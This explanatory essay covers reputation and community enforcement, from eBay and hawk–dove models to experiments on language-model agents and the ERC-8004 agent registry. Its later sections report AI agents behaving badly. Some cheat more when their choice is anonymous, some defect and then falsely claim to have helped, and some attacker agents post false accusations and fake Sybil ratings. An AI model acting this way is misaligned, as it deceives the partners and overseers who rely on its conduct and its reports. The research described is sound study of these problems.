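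A trader who takes a new identity must therefore lose at least 0.53, which is worth 0.5 one period earlier. Traders can impose this loss by refusing to deal with newcomers in their first period. A cheat who changes names then loses 1 in the next period, worth 0.95 today, so cheating leaves him worse off. But honest newcomers lose the same amount, and so do the people who would have dealt with them. If traders stay for 20 periods on average, one in 20 is new at any time, and almost one deal in ten does not happen. Cheats can also get around the waiting period by opening several accounts in advance.

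eBay buyers did put newcomers at a disadvantage, by paying them less, but the penalty was too small to stop a determined cheat. Suppose a lot sells for $15 under a new name and $16.20 under an established one, and costs the seller $9. An honest established seller makes $7.20 per sale. Someone who never sends anything and changes names each time makes $15. Something other than the discount must have kept most sellers honest. Resnick and colleagues suggest that learning to sell on eBay took time and skill, which may have put off dishonest people, and that skilled cheats could perhaps earn more elsewhere. eBay also pursued fraud directly.

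An entry fee makes each new identity costly without blocking newcomers' deals. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a fee of 0.53 would be enough, which is about half the profit from one honest deal. The platform could hold the fee as a deposit and return it to members who leave with a clean record, so honest members would lose only the use of the money while they belong. But some honest newcomers can't afford to pay in advance, and the fee has to rise with the gain from cheating. A deposit that protects buyers when a member sells postcards is almost useless if that member starts offering cars.

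The other remedy is to limit each person to one permanent account. An account with no record then cannot belong to someone who has already cheated under another name, so people can trust newcomers from the start. The fingerprints that Giné and colleagues collected in Malawi worked this way. The account need not show a real name, as long as the issuer can make sure that nobody gets two. But a permanent identity also stops honest people from escaping an unfair rating, so it becomes more important to correct mistakes and let old records expire.

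## What changes when the record shows fights and threats?

People can punish a cheat by avoiding him, but avoiding a violent rival may mean giving him what he wants. If two herders claim the same well and one has a reputation for violence, the other can avoid him only by giving up the well. The violent herder gains from his record, even if everyone who knows about it disapproves.

A record of fights and threats can reward behaviour that a trading record would punish. Someone who yields to a threat may face more threats, because others learn that threatening him works. Someone who fights may lose more than the dispute was worth but still gain overall if later rivals leave him alone.

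### When bystanders are watching

Biologists study such disputes with the hawk–dove game. Two animals want the same food, and each either attacks (hawk) or backs off when attacked (dove). Suppose the food is worth 2 and losing a fight costs 4. These are the average payoffs for the animal choosing the row:

| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

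Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4. Two doves are equally likely to get the food, without a fight. The best reply to a hawk is to play dove, so the actions are strategic substitutes. If no one is watching, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, who all earn 0.5 per encounter on average. A quarter of encounters are fights.

Many animals do watch, including Siamese fighting fish and nightingales, as Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports. In 2001 the biologist Rufus Johnstone added such bystanders to the game. His eavesdroppers play dove against an animal that won its last encounter and hawk against one that lost. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the mix of types at which all three do equally well. In the example,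 they imply:

| | Share of population | Won its last encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 69% |
| Eavesdroppers | 40% | 37.5% |
| Doves | 10% | 6% |

Eavesdroppers attack hawks only 31 percent of the time, since most hawks have just won, but attack doves 94 percent of the time. This prevents some fights. Animals play hawk in 70 percent of cases, so 49 percent of encounters would be fights if they met without any information, but only 44 percent are.

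That is still far more than the 25 percent without eavesdropping, because there are as many hawks as before and eavesdroppers, who attack half the time, have replaced most of the doves. Average earnings fall from 0.5 to 0.125 per encounter.

Aggression survives at this level because a win now brings a hawk more than the food. A hawk that has just won has a 40 percent chance of meeting an eavesdropper next and getting 2 instead of −1, so each win adds an average of 1.2 in the next encounter. If eavesdroppers attacked just as often but at random, hawks would lose an average of 0.1 per encounter and their numbers would shrink.

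Baker and colleagues also modeled animals that meet their own type more often than chance, as relatives do. If relatives meet often enough, doves take over and fighting stops. When they meet less often, eavesdropping usually still increases aggression. In one version of the model it can reduce aggression, but only if fights do little harm, relatives meet moderately often, and eavesdroppers misjudge the last result almost half the time. Because these eavesdroppers are nearly guessing, the exception gives little support for keeping accurate records of fights.

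Johnstone's animals all fight equally well, so a win reveals nothing about strength. *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) assumes instead that the stronger animal always wins. In its groups of three, an animal that loses to the loser of an earlier fight knows it cannot beat the winner, and leaves it alone. Even an animal that won its own fight should avoid another winner if it is fairly weak itself. In this model, eavesdropping reduces fighting. However, the model includes only animals already willing to fight and does not let eavesdropping make them more aggressive, so it could not have produced an increase in fighting. Its reasoning still holds where a record shows who would win, and not merely who is willing to fight.

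### Fighting to impress others

People may use violence to build a reputation even when they gain nothing else from it. In Silverman (2004), *Street Crime and Street Culture*, a small group profits directly from street crime. Everyone else would gain only a reputation for toughness, which makes rivals leave them alone.

Suppose an ordinary resident who commits an assault loses 3 from injuries and the risk of arrest, but his new reputation reduces his losses from robbery by 0.3 per period. With δ = 0.95, that reduction is worth 5.7, so he attacks someone he has no quarrel with. Silverman finds that street reputations have some social benefits, but that the harm is greater once they draw in people like this resident. The model fits the facts that street crime earns little money and that crime rates vary greatly over short distances, though other explanations could fit them too.

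*Better Feared than Loved* (Long 2015) considers two rivals, such as gangs, who live off a population that pays more to whichever it fears more. A fight destroys that period's income, but its result changes which rival people fear more.

Suppose residents think one gang has a 5 percent chance of being tough and the other a 50 percent chance, and they divide an income of 1 between the gangs in proportion to those chances. The gangs know no more about their own toughness than the residents do. If they keep the peace, the less feared gang gets 0.09 in each of two periods, which is worth 0.18 today. If it attacks, it gets nothing now and has a 27.5 percent chance of winning, assuming that a tough gang always beats a weak one. Winning would raise its share to 75 percent, and losing would lower it to 2.5 percent. Attacking is worth 0.21 today, so the gang attacks for the chance to change the residents'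 beliefs.

If the gangs know how tough they are, keeping the peace also affects their reputations. Residents who expect a tough gang to attack will take peace as a sign of weakness, so a record without fights hurts a gang's reputation, unlike a merchant's record without complaints. Even the more feared gang may then attack to save face.

### Does toughness deter people in experiments?

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011), Tingley and Walter ran an experiment at Princeton to test whether a reputation for resolve deters challengers. A student playing the defender faced four or eight entrants in turn. Each entrant saw how the defender had treated earlier challengers, then chose whether to challenge. One third of defenders had payoffs that made them prefer to fight, but entrants could not tell which ones. The others, called uncommitted, earned 300 points if an entrant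 stayed out, 160 if they backed down and 70 if they fought. Fighting therefore earned them 90 points less than backing down, but each later entrant they deterred earned them 140 points more than backing down would have.

Entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender who had backed down before. Uncommitted defenders who fought in the first period earned less in that period but more afterwards. Few of them fought for the sake of fighting, since in a separate game with only one entrant, uncommitted defenders fought 8 percent of the time.

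Most uncommitted defenders backed down the first time, and nearly half never tried to build a reputation, although in theory a defender facing eight entrants should fight any of the first three who enter, and those three should therefore stay out. Some defenders wrote afterwards that they had chosen whatever paid most in the current round. The students who fought early may also have been better players in general, which would explain some of their higher earnings. Greater skill cannot explain why entrants avoided them, because entrants knew only a defender's record.

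Outside the laboratory, aggressive people are victims of violence more often than other people are. One reason may be that their opponents can arm themselves. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, by Benard, Berg and Mize, cites a quarrel in 1850s Corsica in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then a knife. The larger man disarmed him both times, but the small man then borrowed a rifle and shot him dead.

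Benard and colleagues ran two hawk–dove experiments, with 120 and 91 students, to test whether cheap weapons weaken deterrence. In each of 35 rounds, a student competed for 50 points against a partner secretly simulated by a computer. If both challenged, they fought, and the loser lost 100 points. Students could pay to improve their chances in a fight, and the price varied between groups.

When this cost 75 points, students challenged 58 percent of the time if their partner had deferred to them last time and 46 percent if their partner had challenged them, so aggression deterred them. At 25 points, there was no clear difference in either experiment. At 10 points, aggression deterred them again, with challenges in 85 percent of cases after deference and 70 percent after a challenge. The low cost of weapons mainly led students to challenge partners who had been deferential, whereas Benard and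 colleagues had expected it to make them retaliate.

Aggression did not provoke more challenges than deference in any of these conditions. But the students were playing for points, and Benard and colleagues suspect that playing for points did not make them angry enough to take revenge. The students were also reacting to how a partner had treated them, so we can infer little from these figures about how people respond to a rival's fights with others.

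### Does toughness deter other countries?

Governments often say that they must stand firm to protect their reputation. Sceptics doubt that other governments pay attention. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth summarise the sceptics' case in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. Snyder and Diesing found "massive evidence" that leaders believe others judge them by their past conduct, but little evidence that others do. Press found that leaders in the 1930s and the Cold War judged their opponents by power and interests in the current crisis. Mercer argued that people base a reputation only on behaviour they attribute to character. Leaders tend to blame a rival's retreat on circumstances, so backing down may not damage a country's reputation.

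Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) reply that the sceptics looked for evidence in the wrong period. If a country backs down, others may conclude that it cares little about the issue. By the time the next crisis begins, they treat this as a fact about its interests and no longer mention the earlier retreat. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister pointed to Britain's behaviour since the Suez crisis of 1956 and its recent withdrawal from Rhodesia. The Argentine government concluded that Britain would not fight. A historian who studied only the crisis that followed the invasion would miss this discussion of Britain's past.

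They therefore looked at which countries faced new challenges, using data on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They allowed for differences in power, distance, alliances and how many disputes a country had recently been in.

| Country's conduct | Likelihood of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year without using force | More than twice that of a country that had not yielded in ten years |
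| The same, leaving out challenges from the country it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded last year over territory | More than 15 times as high, for new disputes over territory |
| Had not fought and won in ten years | 50% higher than for a country that won last year |

The second row comes closest to community enforcement, because it covers countries that only watched. But the countries that yielded may have been weak in ways the data do not capture, such as an unpopular government, and challengers could have noticed that weakness without knowing about the earlier retreat. The large effect for territory is harder to explain this way, since general weakness should invite disputes over other issues too. The sceptics are probably right that leaders seldom discuss old retreats during a crisis, but wrong to conclude that retreating does a country no harm.

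A record of hostility can also make war more likely. Crescenzi, Kathman and Long (2007), in *Reputation, History, and War*, studied pairs of countries from 1817 to 2000. War was more likely to start between two countries with a hostile history, and also when one had been hostile to countries that resembled the other in power and foreign policy. Crescenzi and colleagues argue that past hostility creates distrust. Each side doubts that the other will keep a settlement, hardliners gain influence, and voters see compromise as weakness. They argue that this distrust outweighs the benefit of past fights, which should help rivals judge each other's strength and settle early.

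This need not contradict Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. A country that wins its fights may deter challengers and still go to war often, because it starts wars itself or because only determined opponents still challenge it. Crescenzi and colleagues did not separate the country that started a war from its opponent, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. Their result is also less certain because reputation had no significant effect on war when they analysed disputes and wars in a single model, although they consider that model unreliable.

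### Does a new leader start afresh?

If a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader, a country can shed a bad reputation by replacing the leader. Renshon and colleagues tested this in two survey experiments, one about countries called A and B and the other about a conflict between the United States and Iran, described in detail. Respondents learned whether a country had stood firm or backed down in the past and whether the same leader was still in charge. They then judged whether the country would stand firm now.

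Past conduct strongly affected respondents' answers even when the leader had changed. The effect was about 50% larger when the leader was the same, so a new leader would inherit roughly two thirds of the old reputation. The leader's own share of the effect was larger when respondents learned that the leader had more influence over foreign policy.

In the historical data, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no significant difference between countries that had replaced the leader who backed down and those that had not. A partial effect of the size found in the surveys could be too small to detect there. In both studies, most of the reputation stays with the country. This prevents a government from escaping its record by changing its leader, but a new leader who would stand firm may have to fight to prove it.

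### Marking the attacker instead of the loser

A record of toughness shows who won or stood firm, regardless of who was in the right. A burglar and a householder would each gain a reputation for winning by beating the other. Knowing which gang attacked first doesn't help Long's residents, because they pay whichever gang they fear more.

People also have different reasons to spread the news. A bully wants everyone to hear what he did, which a cheat would try to hide. A merchant loses little by reporting that an agent robbed him. A shopkeeper who reports that he paid off a gang warns his neighbours, but also tells other gangs that he pays.

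A record of wrongdoing can work in the hawk–dove game too. Suppose the record keeper marks anyone who plays hawk against an unmarked opponent. In the offender's next two encounters, his opponents play hawk and he has to play dove. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.95, an attacker gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next two encounters, a loss worth 1.85 today. Attacking leaves him worse off, so everyone plays dove and earns 1 per encounter, compared with 0.125 when bystanders look only at who won. Opponents are willing to punish an offender because they get 2 instead of 1. The offender will not resist, because he would get −1 instead of 0 and his punishment would start again.

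But the record keeper has to know who started the fight, because someone who punishes an offender plays hawk too. If both got a mark, a punisher would gain 1 and lose 1.85, so nobody would punish. Records of fights therefore need a standing rule, just as records of refusals to help do.

The record can still deter attacks if its keeper makes quite a few mistakes. If the keeper blames the victim instead of the attacker one time in four, an attacker still loses 1.39 on average, more than the 1 gained from the attack. But a quarter of victims would then lose 1.85 on top of what the attacker took.

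### Groups that punish their own members

Sometimes no record keeper can cover everyone. In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin asked how ethnic groups can live in peace if people know the histories of their own group's members but cannot tell another group's members apart. One possibility is that everyone expects a quarrel between two people to spread quickly to both groups, and fear of this deters them from cheating. This resembles contagion, except that people retaliate against a whole group. The other possibility is in-group policing, in which the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish him.

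The threat of a general feud and in-group policing can both keep the peace as long as nobody offends, but a feud does far more damage once somebody does. If a theft sets off a feud between two villages of 100 people each, it can disrupt dealings between 10,000 pairs of people. Under in-group policing, the thief's own village punishes only him. Policing also requires less information, because outsiders only need to know which village he came from, and his neighbours can work out who he is.

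When a villager fights an outsider, his neighbours must also find out who started the fight. If the village punished every member who fought an outsider, its members could not defend themselves, and outsiders could rob them safely. If it accepted every claim of self-defence, every attacker would make one. Either way, the other village would have little reason to leave punishment to the offender's neighbours, and might retaliate against all of them.

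This information is often hard to get. Long points out that observers often cannot know who fired the first shot, and that each side uses propaganda to claim that the other provoked it. A group may also prefer to believe its own member, or fear that punishing him for a fight with outsiders will make the whole group look weak. Groups that police their own members therefore need evidence that both sides accept, such as testimony from a witness who belongs to neither group.

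## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can see past conduct?

Researchers have recently begun to test AI agents in the kinds of games earlier experimenters gave to students. An agent is usually a program that sends a language model the rules, the payoffs and any available record, then plays the move the model returns.

### Histories without conversation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned in writing before answering. They told every agent to earn as many points as it could.

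The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the repetition condition, they kept the same partner. In the reputation condition, they got a new partner at random each round and saw what had happened in that partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version of the reputation condition, they also saw the histories of the partner's earlier partners and of those partners' partners.

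In another setting, agents could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them. In a third, they could sign a contract that made payments depend on what each side did. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this score equals the percentage of cooperative choices.

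| Setting | Average earnings | After users switch to the best earners |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 7 | 2 |
| Same partner throughout | 59 | 99 |
| New partners, short record | 32 | not tested |
| New partners, fuller record | 23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without support for cooperation, all the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated in about half of its choices in most games.

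Records therefore helped, but less than keeping the same partner did. The averages cover four very different games and are uncertain by 10 to 14 points for both kinds of record. The gap between the short and the fuller record could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra information helped.

In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, the gain from defecting against a cooperator (g) and the loss from cooperating with a defector (l) both equal 1. Clark and colleagues proved that records of a player's own actions cannot give people a strict reason to cooperate in such a game. In theory, also showing whom a partner had defected against should have solved this problem, because it shows whether the defection was deserved. The game was also likely enough to continue for future losses to outweigh the gain from defecting. Each round was followed by another with probability 0.8, so a player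 who gained 1 by defecting and then lost three rounds of cooperation would lose 1.95 on average. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation is possible under these conditions, but so is universal defection.

When a partner had defected in the previous round, the agents punished it by defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Some of this difference may come from agents growing warier as the game went on, since everyone started at the same time and partners lacked a history only in the first round, before anyone had been cheated. Even so, agents had little reason to earn a good record if it brought them no better treatment than having no record.

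In further prisoner's dilemma runs, reputation tended to work better when agents saw fewer past rounds. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly. Agents playing with reputation mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of their written reasoning, and never gave reciprocity as a reason.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people also cooperated less with shuffled partners (28.5 percent of the time) than with fixed ones (56.1 percent). Most of the language models in that study cooperated about as much with shuffled partners as with fixed ones, or more.

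### Letting the agents gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had much more success with ALIGN, a system in which agents gossip. In their main test, one agent, the donor, decided whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another, the recipient. No two agents met twice, and only the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The agents were prompted to maximise their own long-term payoff, with a discount factor of 0.99.

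| Model | Help given without gossip | Help given with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average of five runs. For the three models with the lowest rates under gossip, results varied widely between runs, so some groups may have settled on defection. Universal defection is also an equilibrium in this game.

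When the agents knew which round would be the last, gossip did little to increase cooperation among the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models. A self-interested agent has no reputation to protect in the last round, so it defects then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The reasoning models seem to have helped because it benefited them, but some of the chat models kept helping even when it didn't.

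The system usually worked despite lies. In one test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents compared these messages with their own experience and so still earned more than the attackers. In another test, donors could report on themselves. Stronger reasoning models mostly told the truth, while weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have helped, which lowered their earnings in the long run.

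Earlier studies had also found that information about past conduct helps cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes tested this on language-model agents in 2024, but Zhu and colleagues object that their game had a fixed end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents describe and score each other, gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. This system kept cooperation from collapsing in all three of their games, and removing any one part reduced cooperation. The agents preferred to pass on good news rather than bad, which could inflate reputations much as fear of retaliation did on eBay.

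Making conduct public can help agents cooperate even without gossip. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents at first put about 55 percent of what they had into a common fund, then gave less and less. Making contributions public helped protect against this decline.

### Why did gossip do better than histories?

The results of *CoopEval* and ALIGN most likely differ because of what their records contained, though the two studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to settle this. Agents in *CoopEval* see a list of past moves, and each has to work out alone whether a defection deserves punishment. In ALIGN, the messages include a judgment of the conduct, so agents also learn what the others disapprove of.

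Zhu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt said that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Even with that prompt, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. A shared understanding of the record mattered, and the wording of the messages seems to have increased cooperation further.

ALIGN's game also makes conduct easier to interpret. Only one agent chooses at a time, so it is always clear who refused. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players may defect at once, and a later reader has to guess which of them was retaliating. All agents in an ALIGN group also ran on the same model, so they probably understood messages similarly. *CoopEval* was designed for mixed populations, where one model may mean an action as fair punishment and another may treat it as cheating.

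Differences in how much future rounds count are a weaker explanation. A benefit of 1 in every later round is worth 99 today at ALIGN's discount factor but only 4 at *CoopEval*'s. In ALIGN, agents generally helped less when the discount factor was lower. But in *CoopEval*, reputation worked better when the game was likely to end sooner, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

ALIGN's agents also reviewed their experience before acting, and some prompts explained the equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues found that these aids helped some weaker models but were not the main cause of cooperation. A cleaner test would add messages to the games in *CoopEval* and change nothing else.

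### Does it matter to an agent that others are watching?

Records can discipline agents only if agents treat partners according to their past conduct and also act differently when their own conduct will be seen. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured these two responses separately in five small open models. In each trial, an agent played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma after seeing its partner's public score, from −5 to 5, and a matching short history. The prompt also told the agent either that future opponents would see its choice or that the choice was anonymous.

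| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners, compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice would go on record | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation when no score was shown | 60% | 20% |

The agents gave far more attention to their partners' records than to their own. But no future opponents ever appeared, so an agent could not learn from experience that a bad score would hurt it. Being observed might have a larger effect in a lasting market.

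When their choice was anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes cheated partners with a perfect score of 5 more often than partners with a score of 4. Cheating earned 2 extra points if the partner cooperated and 1 if the partner defected, so the expected gain was largest against partners with a perfect score, who were the most likely to cooperate.

Agents may pay less attention to a partner's reputation once they have their own experience of that partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. The prompt described each partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly based on a questionnaire. Across Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 62 percent with partners described as cooperative and 42 percent with those described as competitive.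 The partner's actual conduct mattered much more, with cooperation rates of 91 percent for generous partners and 18 percent for exploitative ones. The experiment did not include a record of real deals, which might influence models more than a questionnaire.

The three models behaved very differently in the last round, when a partner could no longer respond. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner also had a good reputation. De Melo and colleagues point out that someone who knows which model an agent uses could use that knowledge to time a betrayal.

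### How models judge someone who refuses to help

A platform could also use a language model to decide who gets a bad mark. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenes in which one person helped or refused to help another, and asked for a verdict of good or bad. The prompt included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the person who needed help.

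Almost all the models rated helping a good person as good and refusing to help one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad person as good, but their ratings of refusing to help a bad person varied. Older models tended to rate every refusal as bad, as in image scoring. In most model families, newer versions moved toward simple standing, under which it is acceptable to refuse to help a bad person. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, under which it is also bad to help a bad person.

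Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who copied whichever strategies earned most, in a setting where help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. When everyone shared one set of reputations, cooperation reached about 96 percent under stern judging, 75 percent under simple standing and 51 percent under image scoring. When people kept private opinions, Llama 3.3's rule led to almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, did better because it ignores the recipient's reputation, which observers would disagree about. The model whose rule works best for a central register could therefore be the worst choice if each agent judges for itself.

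When Pires and colleagues instructed models to maximise cooperation, all the models they tested moved toward image scoring, which makes cooperation less common under a shared register. Nearly all the models also judged people differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the setting of the story affected the verdicts more than the names did.

Judging conduct in groups is harder still. Wei and colleagues found that language models became more inclined to punish when they had more social information. But they did not fully follow the rule that sustained cooperation in the group model, which is to help when everyone else is good and stop when one member is bad.

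### Learning the value of a reputation from reward

Language models may cooperate partly because their training text discusses reputation. A program that starts without this knowledge has to learn that a good reputation brings rewards, which is difficult because the rewards arrive late and through others. If the program helps someone, the recipient rates it, later partners read the rating, and some of them then give more. With ordinary learning methods, the program can detect that its income rose or fell but has difficulty tracing the change to an earlier act.

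*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the learner model how each of the others gives and rates. The learner then calculates how giving slightly more now would change its ratings and, through them, its later income. It also learns how to rate others, without knowing in advance what any rating means.

In the main test, the learner's partners included one that gave more when both sides had good reputations and one that never gave anything. The learner reached 99 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, while two established learning methods ended up giving almost nothing. When each pair could meet only once, the learner's payoff fell to 79 percent of the full-cooperation level. It still gave according to the recipient's reputation, but it now rated everyone alike.

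In a prisoner's dilemma against partners who used stern judging, the program learned to manage its reputation but also to cheat some partners in good standing. All the other players followed fixed rules, so the experiment shows that a program can learn to fit into a working reputation system, but not that a group of learners would create one. Lin and colleagues note that in an earlier study, learners with public labels began to cooperate only when the researchers added either an extra reward or players with fixed strategies.

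In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) got a whole group of learning programs to cooperate. Fifteen programs played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five that changed every round. They cooperated about 95 percent of the time with reputation and always defected without it. But each program's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was added to its reward. Moving from the worst reputation to the best therefore added 2 per round, while defecting gained only 1. The programs would have gained more by cooperating even if no program had treated defectors differently, so this is weak evidence for community enforcement.

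How far the gossip spread made little difference in that game, where each program observed four others every round. It mattered more in a second game, in which ten programs gathered apples that stopped growing back once a patch was picked bare. When the programs shared opinions with everyone, they gathered the most apples but divided them less equally than when they shared only with neighbours. Wu and Silva suggest that once everyone knew of a program's bad reputation, the program could not escape repeated punishment.

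### From test games to agents in use

These experiments are most useful for comparing records under the same conditions. In ALIGN, the same models with the same goals went from never helping to nearly always helping once they could gossip. This is good evidence that language models can use a record to sustain cooperation, but the percentages are a poor guide to how agents will behave in real markets.

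Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding agents that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Llama showed no such improvement. A company's purchasing agent will have instructions about prices, deadlines and customers, but its owner may not mention reputation.

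The games were also short. Those in *CoopEval* lasted five rounds on average, and the scores in ALIGN's main test imply that each agent decided only four times whether to help, although the prompt described the game as endless. Games this short cannot show whether cooperation would survive months of mistakes, or whether an agent would build a good reputation over hundreds of small deals and then cheat on a large one. The agents played for points rather than money. Points can reproduce the ratio between the gain from cheating and the gain from honesty, but they give nobody a reason to spend weeks looking for a way to forge the record.

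Language models are also unreliable substitutes for human subjects. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models, and all of them cooperated either not at all or far more than the 20 to 50 percent typical of people in prisoner's dilemma studies. Lessons from human markets may therefore not apply to AI agents, or vice versa.

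Developers also replace models faster than researchers can study them. de Melo and colleagues included a game in which cooperating earned a higher payoff whatever the partner did. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in only about 60 percent of rounds, while the newer models always cooperated. Some of the older models' responses to reputation may therefore have come from misunderstanding the game. The newer models in these studies already have successors, so a platform relying on a record would have to test its effect again whenever its members change models.

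## Can the records now kept on AI agents be trusted?

On a public register of AI agents, anyone can create extra identities to praise themselves or attack a rival, which no agent could do in the laboratory games. One such register follows ERC-8004, a standard for identifying and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed the first version of the standard, and the register went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets held more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026.

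### How the register works

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token, which its owner can sell or give away. The token points to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The designers also planned a Validation Registry for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running the same job again. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working Validation Registry on the three blockchains it studied.

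A rating consists of a number, up to two tags that indicate what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a rating, which marks it as withdrawn but does not delete it. Anyone can post a reply to a rating.

Anyone with a blockchain account may rate any agent, except the agent's owner and those the owner has authorised to manage it. The 2025 draft was stricter. An agent gave a client permission to rate it by accepting a job, and could not revoke that permission. A reply in the forum thread *ERC-8004* explained that agents would otherwise revoke it after every bad rating. Others in the thread objected that the permission rule discouraged feedback without stopping fake raters, and the live version omits it. Without the rule, honest clients can complain more easily, but strangers can also attack an agent they have never dealt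 with.

### Who registered, and who rated

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
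| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents are placeholders. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that the first 10,000 agents appeared in under eight hours and belonged to only 394 wallets. One address wrote 645 of the dataset's 980 ratings. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) reports that by 9 June about 95 percent of the agents on Ethereum had no raters, and that agents rarely rated each other. Agents may deal with each other more often than the blockchain shows, but the register contains little sign of a community that could punish a cheat.

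Some raters may have had real dealings with the agents but left out the evidence. Xiong and colleagues checked for this and found that only 6.2 percent of raters on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that agents commonly use for payments. Some of the other ratings may still be genuine, because a free service leaves no payment record, but nobody can tell which.

The Sybil figures are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged raters whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, directly or through other accounts. This method can flag honest customers, since one company may fund many of their accounts for honest reasons, and it can miss a careful cheat who funds each false account separately. However, the largest groups also gave one agent after another the same scores with the same tags, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other ratings,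 the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

### Four tests for a score

Xiong and colleagues set four tests for a trustworthy score, and an average of all an agent's ratings on ERC-8004 fails each of them.

| A trustworthy score must | What ERC-8004 allows | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Combine only comparable numbers | Ratings on different scales, yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts | Set a unit and range for each tag |
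| Withstand a few false ratings | One extreme rating can move an average anywhere | Use a median, cap values and limit each rater's influence |
| Reflect real dealings | Ratings without evidence | Require proof of a payment or task, or mark ratings that lack it |
| Cost more to manipulate than the manipulation is worth | Ratings for a small transaction fee | Make raters risk a deposit, or give more weight to larger payments |

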